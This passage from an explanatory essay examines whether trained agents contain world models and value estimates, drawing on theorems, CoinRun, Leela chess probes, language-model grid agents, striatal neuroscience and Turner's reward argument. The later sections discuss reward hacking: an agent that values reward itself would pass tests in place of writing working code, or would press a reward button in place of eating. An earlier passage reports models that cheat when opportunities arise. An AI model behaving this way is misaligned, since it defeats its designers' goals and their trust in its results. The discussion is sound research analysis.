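An agent that performs well on many different goals reveals far more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that choose an action based on a goal and the history so far. A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

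The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This requirement is called the regret bound. The environment must be finite and unchanging, and the agent must observe its state fully and be able to get from any state to any other.

From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate every transition probability. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 3 succeeds 70 percent of the time, and eating sends the agent back to the middle instead of ending the episode. The observer gives the agent the goal of trying this step ten times and correctly predicting whether it will succeed more than r times. The agent makes its prediction with its opening move, going right for "more than r" and left for "at most r." An ideal agent predicts "more than r" when r is 6 or less,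 because the probability of seven or more successes is 0.65. At r = 7 it switches to "at most r," which has a probability of 0.62. The switch shows that the median number of successes is seven, so the probability that the step succeeds is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range.

If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

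For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. At depth 1,001, an observer could recover the probability to within 0.065 even from an agent with only a tenth of the ideal success rate. Rare events are harder to recover. If a step has one chance in a thousand of opening a trapdoor, the estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An observer who used the recovered model to work out values might then leave out the trapdoor.

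Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all goals that concern only the next step, whatever the transition probability is, so its policy provides no information about that probability.

"General Agents Contain World Models" tests a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on longer and longer records of random movement, which made them competent at deeper goals. At every depth they failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound does.

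Richens and colleagues present their procedure as a counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning. The procedure takes a policy and its goals and returns the environment. An observer who uses it must already know which goal the agent is pursuing at each moment, so the result can't be evidence about the agent's goals.

### A table that meets the bound

The theorem applies to a policy, which is a function from histories and goals to actions, so it also applies to a table that meets the regret bound. Such a table need not be enormous, because the proof uses only a small subset of the goals. The slippery corridor has 50 possible transitions (five cells, two actions and five cells to land in). With 100 attempts at each transition, there are 101 betting thresholds per transition, so 5,050 rows are enough for the opening moves. Another 50 rows specify how the agent gets back to the right cell and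 tries again.

In the rows for stepping right from cell 3, the opening move changes from right to left when the threshold reaches 70. An observer can therefore read the probability of 0.7 off the table from where the entries change, but the table agent never does this. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) considers the objection that a lookup table could do the same job, and argues that the table would be infeasibly large in any complex setting and could handle a new kind of goal only by interpolating naively between its existing rows. This practical argument is a good reason to expect that an agent that handles many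 unfamiliar goals uses something other than a table. But it is separate from the theorem, and like the argument from program length, it is compatible with many kinds of computation besides planning.

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often said to prove that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes the system's entropy has a deterministic policy. That policy could be the same action in every state, so by this standard a policy of always moving right would count as a model of the corridor.

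### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the failure rate δ has to be below one half, because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

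Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough if the agent does not randomize. The observer can ask whether the agent would rather aim for several successes in a row or for a single failure. On the slippery floor, three successes in a row have probability 0.343 and one failure has probability 0.3, so an ideal agent aims for the successes. Four in a row have probability 0.24, so when the choice is between four successes and one failure, it aims for the failure. These two choices place the probability of a successful step between 0.68 and 0.72.

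The extension to hidden states holds even if every cell looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has, and since there is no time limit, it can do so by wandering at random after its opening move. The only choice that takes intelligence is the opening move, a bet that requires knowing the probability. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks alike could be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about how the world works.

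An agent that can't see everything that matters may need memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves selection theorems, which derive facts about an agent's internal structure from its performance. The theorems require low regret only on average over a set of tests, each a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions.

Suppose a tone sounds at the start of each walk. After a high tone, the larger meal is at the right end nine times in ten, and after a low tone only one time in ten. The tone has stopped by the time the agent reaches cell 3 and has to bet on where the meal is. If both tones leave the agent's memory in the same state, it must bet the same way after both. It wins half its bets on average across the two tones, while an agent that remembers the tone wins nine in ten. The forgetful agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Any agent with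 much lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the tones. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that an agent must hold its information about the world in memory if its input doesn't identify the task or environment it is in.

These bets show which outcome the agent considers more likely but not how likely, since it bets the same way whether it puts the probability at 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi measures the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and lotteries with different odds, much as Amin and Singh used gambles to measure rewards.

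Nayebi's theorem about memory, unlike the theorems about policies, concerns something inside the agent, but it still doesn't exclude a lookup table. A table with a separate row for every possible history distinguishes the two tones because it distinguishes all histories. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to remember anything that the tests leave out. Nayebi suggests that when the right bet depends on changing circumstances, an agent needs lasting internal variables that track those circumstances. He compares these variables to emotions or bodily drives, though he makes no claim about feelings. The comparison may be apt for some agents, but the memory of a tone records which situation the agent is in, not whether that situation is good or bad for it.

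### Working backward from stored values

The stored-value agent has no map of the corridor, yet an observer can reconstruct one from its six stored values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called P-learning. It keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the model fits them, the reverse of Q-learning, which adjusts the values to fit the environment. The observer must know the agent's Q-values, its policy and its reward function.

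In the original corridor, entering a cell is worth the reward there plus 0.9 times the best value available afterward. For cells 1 to 5, these totals are 4, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The agent stores 8.1 for stepping right from cell 2. If the observer knows that each step has a fixed destination, this one must lead to cell 3, because entering no other cell is worth 8.1. The same comparison gives the correct destination for the other five steps.

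The method can fail for two reasons. If both meals were worth 10, entering cell 2 would be worth as much as entering cell 4, and we could not distinguish the two cells by their values. And if steps can have random results, a value of 8.1 could also come from a step that leads to cell 2 with a probability of 53 percent and to cell 4 with a probability of 47 percent. Values for additional goals help, because each goal gives another equation for the same unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, for almost every choice of rewards, one goal is enough if there is no randomness, and a number of goals equal to the number of states is enough if there is. Using a single reward with many discount factors and policies is not a general substitute for using more goals.

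In practice, they needed few goals. In one experiment, they trained Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to move its fingertip to four positions. The arm's stored values were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for unfamiliar goals, including making the joints turn at a certain speed, although the original training had rewarded only positions.

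Letcher and colleagues describe this as a generalization ability hidden in the agent. But the researchers, not the agent, worked out how to reach the new speeds. They extracted the model, stated the new goal and ran a planning algorithm. Similarly, in the corridor, an observer who has reconstructed the map from the agent's stored values can compute at once what to do when the right-hand meal shrinks to 1, while the agent keeps walking right until it relearns those values.

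### From a world model to a value function

An observer with a recovered world model can compute V^π for the agent's policy under any reward function they specify. This makes it easier to attribute a value function to the agent in the weakest sense, as something an observer can calculate. It doesn't show that the agent calculates one, let alone that the agent cares about the reward.

Another experiment by Letcher and colleagues separates world models from goals directly. They trained two agents to drive a car in a hilly valley, one to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The two extracted world models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Someone who saw only these models would have had little chance of telling which agent had which goal.

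A mistaken assumption about the reward can also lead the observer to infer the wrong world. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the left-hand meal is worth 10 and the right-hand meal 4. The agent stores 4 for stepping left from cell 2, so the observer concludes that this step leads to the far right end and, by the same reasoning, that stepping right from cell 4 leads to the far left end. The stored values fit this impossible corridor perfectly. As with beliefs and preferences, the observer has to know either the reward or the world to infer the other.

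It is also difficult to attribute values to an agent that accepts any goal. If such an agent meets the regret bound, it pursues or avoids food depending on its instructions. A taxi driver who can find the best route to any address knows the city very well, but nobody would infer from this that the driver wants to be at the airport. The agent might value carrying out instructions, or it might value nothing at all. The theorems are consistent with both possibilities because they assume only that the agent succeeds.

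### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

The question of lookup tables also arises for language models, which are competent at many tasks. The LessWrong post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (March 2026) tried to explain why these models did not behave like the relentless optimizers its author would have predicted in 2019. It proposed that a model is a huge collection of small, overlapping circuits, each of which performs only a limited number of sequential steps, though one circuit's output can be another's input. On this view, the model in effect looks up a suitable circuit for each piece of text instead of searching for the best way to achieve a goal.

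The post supports this with observations of models from early 2026, which often seem to try one strategy after another without using the details of a failure to design the next attempt. When they cheat or misbehave, they appear to seize an opportunity, with little effort to hide it or make it part of a larger plan. The author also infers that training might make a model safe circuit by circuit, and guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The author allows that stronger models might turn out differently.

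Several readers accepted much of the description but rejected the conclusions. Part of the argument is that a model passes little information from one step to the next, since each token, or piece of text, carries only about ten bits. Readers replied that a model can also use its internal states from earlier positions, which hold far more. Others pointed out that people rely on shallow heuristics too, and that simple mechanisms can add up to reasoning, since even single logic gates can be combined to make any program. If so, the shallowness of each circuit does not show that the whole system lacks a search or a goal. The author conceded that long chains of written reasoning, which let a model perform many more steps in sequence, complicate the theory and might even make it moot.

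*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) predicts that a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Researchers could test this using chess with slightly altered rules, which is about as difficult as ordinary chess but much rarer. The prediction is testable only if they decide in advance what counts as similar. Otherwise, they can explain any success by finding a resemblance afterward.

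The theory of shallow circuits is compatible with the theorems about world models. If a collection of circuits meets the regret bound on deep enough goals, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, however shallow each circuit is. But the collection might still resemble thousands of light-followers, each tuned by training to a cue that usually accompanies success. Its choices alone do not show whether it also contains a value estimate.

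## Value estimates found inside networks and brains

Researchers who look inside an agent still have to decide what counts as finding a value there, and they use two standards of evidence. In decoding, they record the agent's internal activity and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the value from it. In intervention, they alter the activity and check whether the agent's choice changes as it would if that activity were a value.

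Decoding is the easier standard, and even the table agent can meet it. This agent registers only which cell it is in, but a probe can convert that position into a value estimate. Multiplying the cell number by 0.95 and adding 6.18 gives 8.08, 9.03 and 9.98 for cells 2, 3 and 4, very close to the true values of 8.1, 9 and 10. If someone shrinks the right-hand meal, the true values fall while the probe's output stays the same, so it is useful to test a probe under changed rewards.

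A stricter test is to change the stored numbers. The stored-value agent holds 7.29 for stepping left from cell 3 and 9 for stepping right. If these numbers work as values, raising the first by 1 should make no difference, raising it by 2 should make the agent step left instead of right, and raising both by 5 should make no difference. The table agent's row for cell 3 has no such threshold, because it holds a direction. The light-follower's sensor readings would also pass this test, but they don't depend on the food. A functionalist therefore needs to know both the causes and the effects of the state.

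### The critic in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

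The training method gives each agent two parts. An actor picks the moves, and a critic estimates the reward still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. The actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it picks a move. In the corridor, the critic would learn the values 8.1, 9 and 10, and the actor would learn a probability of stepping right in each cell. If an engineer deleted the critic after training, the actor would still walk right. It would then be the same as the table agent, except with probabilities in place of directions.

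The critic outputs a value estimate, so researchers can read it without a probe. Langosco and colleagues recorded this estimate for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor "move right." When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that followed this estimate would have stopped there or turned back, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times that it got there. The earlier result is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent wanted to reach the wall.

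The critic's number came from rewards and shaped the actor during training, so a functionalist could say that the learning system as a whole had a value for reaching the wall. But nothing the finished runner does depends on that number, though in many agents of this type the actor and critic share most of their layers, so the actor may still use some of the same information. Anyone who took the critic's output for the runner's own value would have predicted the wrong behavior at the permeable wall.

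### Three ways to store chess skill

A chess program can choose its moves by comparing values or by copying a strong player. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks of both kinds on human games annotated by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through future moves. The networks themselves do no explicit search. The first learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, the second the chance of winning from a position, and the third which move Stockfish would play. The first resembles the stored-value agent and the third resembles the table agent, although both networks must handle positions they have never seen. To choose a move, the second also needs the rules of chess, because it has to rate the position each move leads to.

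| What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | Puzzles solved | Relative strength with equal data (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | Takes the highest | 83.3% | +252 |
| Value of a position | Leaves the opponent the lowest | 77.5% | +264 |
| Stockfish's move | Takes the most probable | 65.7% | 0 |

The puzzle scores come from networks trained on the same games. Because each position has many legal moves, those games gave the first network about 30 times as many examples as the others. When all three got the same number of examples, the two value networks were about equally strong. They led the copying network by roughly 250 rating points, which corresponds to scoring about four-fifths of the points in a match. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the copying network may be weaker largely because it sees only the best move in each position and not how the other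 moves compare.

The two value networks are designed so that the predicted value causes the move, so altering the prediction can alter the move. Stockfish's annotations give every forced checkmate a value of 100 percent, so the networks' predictions don't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. As a result, a network that predicted move values passed up the faster win in one game, and such a program may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses.

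A skeptic could reply that the network only predicts another program's estimate and was never rewarded for winning. As with the planner, the preference for higher numbers lies in the instruction to take the highest, which here is ordinary code outside the network. The complete program, including that code, has a good claim to a value state in the functionalist's sense, while the network alone has only a prediction. The copying network's training target doesn't settle the question, because the network might compute values internally to choose a move.

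### Value and policy inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has a network with two outputs. A policy head gives a probability for each move, and a value head predicts the result of the game. In normal play, a tree search uses the policy head to pick which moves to explore and the value head to rate the positions reached, and the engine plays the move it has explored most. Researchers often remove the search and choose moves using the policy head alone, which still produces strong play.

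Even without the search, the network looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity with that from a slightly altered position. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, the network's confidence in the right move fell unusually far when the patch covered the square where the player would move a piece two moves later. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found similar but weaker effects up to the seventh move. When two lines of play were available, disrupting the squares for one often made the network choose the other. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected the network's choice of move.

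Look-ahead is a sign of planning, but the plan may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer and the final output was wrong. Many of the right answers were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. In one example, cutting a single connection that carried information about the later move reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

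In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head chose. As in CoinRun, the part of the network that picks the move disagreed with the part that estimates value. But this comparison required running the network again on the position after each move. The policy head had received only the position before the move, so the result doesn't show that the better estimate was available when the network chose.

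The search makes this comparison. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. So whether Leela's value estimate guides its play depends on what we count as the agent. In the full engine, the estimate responds to the position, combines with the rules of chess and changes the move, which meets most of a functionalist's requirements. When the policy head plays alone, an engineer could delete the value head, like the critic, without changing the move.

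Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. They pushed the activity at a late layer in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is causal evidence that something like caution influences the network's moves. It is less clear that the network values safety, because a cautious rule of thumb that usually accompanies winning would have the same effect, and the caution here sometimes overrides a forced checkmate.

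In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for value estimates in the intermediate computation of a newer Leela network. They broke the network's activity into thousands of simpler components, called features, and checked what each responds to. One late feature is active mainly when the network predicts a value above 0.8, close to a certain win. Of its sampled activations, 89.9% came from such positions, but it was active in only 41.6% of the places where it should be under that description. For a matching feature that marks nearly lost positions, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%.

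These figures meet the decoding standard. Lin and colleagues also altered features to see how the move probabilities changed, but the case they trace in detail depends on tactical features, such as which squares a bishop controls. A feature that marks the whole position as won doesn't distinguish one move from another, just as adding 5 to both of the stored-value agent's entries doesn't change its step. To find the values behind a choice, researchers would need features that represent how good particular moves are.

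### Beliefs and values in language model agents

A language model has no output for value, so researchers must look for evidence of its goals in other measurements. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move toward a goal square one step at a time. They scored its moves against the best route and used probes to decode its internal representation of the grid. The best probes identified the contents of about 70 to 75 percent of the cells and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions.

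The researchers could then check whether the model's bad moves were reasonable given its mistaken picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute these to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That explanation is plausible, but 57.9% probably overstates how many mistakes it accounts for. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some mistakes will be optimal on a wrong map by chance. Also, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, against 82.5% on the decoded one, which suggests that the probes missed information the model was using.

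This study did not extract a value estimate from the model, and the goal was known because the prompt stated it. One behavioral result suggests that the model was also drawn to something besides the goal. In a version with a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of its walks, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The model may have learned from games that keys are worth having, or it may just tend to produce moves toward keys. Measuring how the model represents the grid can't distinguish these explanations.

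Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an estimate of value in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They placed the same model in a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and analyzed 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes on its activations, and its values with inverse reinforcement learning. Each state's value was a weighted sum of the activations typical of that state, and they chose the weights that best predicted the model's moves. So they fitted the values to behavior, although they computed them from internal activity.

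The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by its choice of move:

R = max over a′ of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)].

Here a is the move the model made, g is the fitted value, and each average is taken over the states the model might believe it is in. If an agent in the corridor believed it was in cell 3, valued cells 2 and 4 at 8.1 and 10, and stepped left, its gap would be 1.9. Okcu and colleagues measured the gap twice, once when they forced the model to answer immediately and once after it had reasoned in writing.

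| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position decoded, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Moves predicted by the fitted values, in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Expected gain from knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs and fitted values, even though the probes recovered its position less accurately. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves how the model turns information into action, not the information itself. But the fitted values predicted fewer than half the moves, and random guessing would get a quarter right. A large gap between predicted and actual moves could mean that the model failed to act on its values, or that the fitted values weren't its values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the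 two conditions, so part of the improved agreement may come from a better fit.

In a related experiment with a four-room grid, they fitted the same kind of value function to the optimal moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The probe on the table agent suggests reading this result cautiously. If activations reveal where the agent is, a fitted function can use that position to rank the moves, whether or not the model does. The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the model has the information to rank the moves correctly but doesn't use it.

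Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that declared its second choice correct switched the choice every time if the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 0.95. Changing the activations was much less effective. A probe could use activity near the end of the reasoning to predict how settled the model's choice was, but pushing that activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activity in a window of 12 tokens redirected 20.8% of choices. Arghal and colleagues similarly found that the moves changed when they patched every layer at once but not when they patched a single layer.

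These failures don't prove that the activity has no role, because a model may store the same information in several places. But neither study showed that altering a value changes the choice to match. The values remain an observer's summary of what the model did, and a functionalist has no grounds yet for saying they are in the model.

### Neurons for value or for choice

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, an animal learns which of two actions brings more reward while electrodes record its neurons. Researchers fit a learning model such as Q-learning to the animal's choices to estimate the value of each action on each trial. They then look for neurons whose firing correlates with one of these estimates.

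Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argue that the studies behind this claim have at least one of two problems. The first is that neural firing and the estimated values can both drift slowly over a session. Two unrelated quantities that drift often appear correlated, as the prices of two unrelated stocks may both rise over a month. A standard statistical test that treats every trial as independent will then wrongly identify neurons as value neurons.

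The other problem is that the neuron may represent a different quantity involved in the decision, such as the policy. Like the actor in CoinRun, an animal could learn how often to go left without storing what going left is worth. In principle, an experimenter could tell the two apart by raising only the reward on the right. A neuron for the value of going left should fire as before, while a neuron for the probability of going left should fire less. This difference is easy to miss in noisy data. Suppose a policy neuron's firing rises with the value of left and falls with the value of right, and the test detects each relationship 60 percent of the time, independently. In 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of such neurons, the test will detect exactly one relationship, and the researchers will label the neuron a value neuron. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter analysis to previously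 identified neurons, they did not find action values.

Hayden and Niv (2021) extend the doubt to the rest of the brain in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They propose that brains don't, by default, choose by computing values on a common scale. Animals could instead learn policies directly, and people could follow rules of thumb that don't assign numbers to options.

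Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalyzing recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus with tests that allow for slow drift. They found that drift could not fully account for the value signals, but that these signals were mixed with signals for other decision variables. Their reply therefore answers the first problem better than the second.

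Recordings from monkeys show that a single neuron's activity can depend on both an object's value and the decision to take it. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes 125 neurons recorded while two monkeys decided whether to take an object or wait for another. One neuron fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was going to take the object. Its activity therefore can't simply be an input that the monkey weighs before deciding.

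*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* provides causal evidence from mice. Researchers recorded 5,109 striatal units from eight mice and found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of the units. Dopamine neurons are widely thought to signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected, like the correction term in Q-learning. The result therefore supports one half of the causal role of value, that something like reward changes it. The values still came from a Q-learning model, however. To establish the other half, that value affects choice, an experimenter would have to alter those striatal signals directly and see whether the mice chose differently, with a larger change needed when one option was much better than the other.

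## Whether an agent that is optimal for reward values reward

Researchers who can't find a value estimate inside a network might hope to infer the network's values from how they trained it. They wrote the reward function and the training worked, so it is natural to think that the network cares about reward. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. Training favors behavior that gets more reward.
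2. So the trained agent's policy is optimal for reward.
3. So the agent has the value function that goes with that reward.
4. So the agent values reward.

It would be worrying if an agent that is optimal for reward valued reward. Designers reward an agent for something that usually accompanies what they want, such as passing tests when they want working code. An agent that valued the reward itself would stop trying to write working code whenever it found an easier way to get the reward.

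The inference from optimality to valuing depends on what it means for an agent to "have" a value function. All four walkers in the corridor have the values 8.1, 9 and 10 in the sense that an observer can compute them. An optimal policy doesn't guarantee that an agent has them in any stronger sense, because the table agent is optimal and contains no value estimate. Being able to compute a value function for an agent is no evidence that the agent cares about anything, since an observer can also compute one for a ball on a sloping floor. The designer's knowledge of the reward doesn't help either, because many other rewards would make the same policy optimal.

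Training favors behavior that gets reward, but it equally favors whatever else that behavior achieves during training. A policy is optimal only for a particular environment. If food and reward always arrive together in that environment, an agent can be optimal without ever having to choose between them.

### A button that pays without feeding

Suppose an engineer installs a button in cell 3 of the corridor. An agent in that cell can press it instead of stepping left or right. Pressing it ends the episode and gives a reward of 12 but no food. The meals still give rewards of 10 and 4, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

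| Cell | Best total from food | Total from the button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.8 |

An optimal agent goes to the button from every cell, even from cell 4, where the large meal is one step away. From there, the button is only slightly better than the meal. If the button gave 11, it would be worth only 9.9 from cell 4, less than the meal, and an agent that cared only about reward would eat the meal. So walking to the food doesn't prove that an agent prefers food to reward.

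The old corridor had no button, so an agent that was optimal there could respond to the button in the new one in any way. The table agent and the light-follower walk past it. The stored-value agent needs a new entry for pressing. If that entry starts at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, it never presses. If it is still learning and sometimes tries other actions, three presses with α = 0.5 raise the entry to 6, then 9, then 10.5, which is more than the 9 it stores for stepping right.

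The planner's response depends on what its stored rewards represent. The figures 10 and 4 could be the values of two meals, or they could be predictions of the scores the scoring system will give. This made no difference in the old corridor, because both kinds of planner did the same arithmetic there. If both know everything about the button, the planner that stores the values of meals assigns 0 to pressing it, because pressing brings no food, and walks right. The planner that predicts scores assigns 12 to pressing it and goes to the button.

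In the new corridor, an optimal agent gives up a meal for a larger reward. If the agent weighs its options by discounted totals, this limits how much it can care about the meal for its own sake. Let f be the value the agent places on the large meal beyond the reward of 10. Going to the button from cell 4 makes sense only if 10.8 is at least 10 + f, so f is at most 0.8.

But the agent might not weigh anything, since a table with the rows "right," "press" and "left" is also optimal in this corridor. Because pressing the button always produces the reward, the behavior also fits an agent that just likes pressing buttons. The engineer could build another corridor in which a visibly disconnected button gives no reward. An agent that was optimal in both corridors would ignore that button, but it might still be responding to the wire rather than valuing reward.

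### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to care mainly about reward. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. This definition is behavioral. It requires no representation of reward inside the agent and no search for ways to get it, so even a lookup table could qualify. (The button corridor is not quite Turner's test, because the food there still pays. The engineer would have to stop rewarding meals.)

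Turner argues that reward during training strengthens the thoughts that led to it. For example, someone who enjoys a slice of pizza becomes more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" again. If the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought gets stronger too. But the reward doesn't create thoughts about reward in someone who had none.

REINFORCE, one of the simpler training methods that Turner had in mind, makes this concrete. The agent keeps a score h for each action in a state and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(h). After it takes an action and collects a discounted total of G, the scores change as follows:

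- The score of the action taken rises by αG(1 − π), where π is that action's probability.
- The score of each other action falls by αG times its own probability.

Suppose that in cell 3 an agent steps left with probability 0.3, steps right with probability 0.6 and presses the button with probability 0.1, and that α is 0.1. If it walks right and eats the large meal, G is 9 and the probability that it presses next time falls to about 0.077. If it presses, G is 12 and that probability rises to 0.37. The reward determines how much the policy changes, but the policy doesn't use the reward as an input when it picks an action. An agent that almost never presses gets almost no push toward pressing, and every meal makes pressing rarer.

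For the same reason, Turner rejects arguments based on theorems that certain algorithms converge to the optimal policy. He argues that if those theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. The theorems require the learner to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. So a trained agent can fall short of optimal in exactly the cases that would show whether it prefers reward to the task.

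Turner also considers an agent that does know about the button. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash away. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it already makes plans to put trash away. It can foresee that if it pressed the button, it would come to care about button presses and leave the trash alone, so it has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks most people avoid stimulating their own reward circuits for a similar reason.

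This part of the argument assumes that training gave the robot a goal about trash. But training alone is no better evidence for that goal than for a goal about reward. The robot might be more like the light-follower, responding to a collection of cues in ways that happened to produce tidy rooms. It would then have no goal to protect from the button.

Turner argues more convincingly against the idea that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but most animals don't have that aim. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

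He also claims that designers shouldn't think of reward as a measure of how good outcomes are. Potential shaping supports this claim. Cell 4 had the lowest value under the shaped reward in the corridor, but nobody who used that reward to speed up training would think cell 4 was a bad place to be.

Turner has since qualified the argument. A 2023 note restricts it to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a world model. He allows that capable agents may have weaker, secondary values concerning reward, and that some people do care about reward for its own sake. He had originally asked why an untrained agent would think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it" any more than "if putting trash away leads to a blue wall, do it." In his most important revision, in 2025, he acknowledged that he had not understood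 that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would make such thoughts possible from the start. A model that has read about graders and rewards can reason about them in its first training task, and the training may then reinforce that reasoning. Turner now says the question is empirical.

### Agents that do pursue reward

Some of Turner's critics reply that the training method doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. A method with no world model can produce a network that adapts to changed rewards, like the recurrent network that changes arms after the payoffs swap. Engineers can also compress a planner that needs a lot of computation into a fast rule that ignores reward. So we can't conclude that an agent doesn't pursue reward just because it was trained with a policy gradient method.

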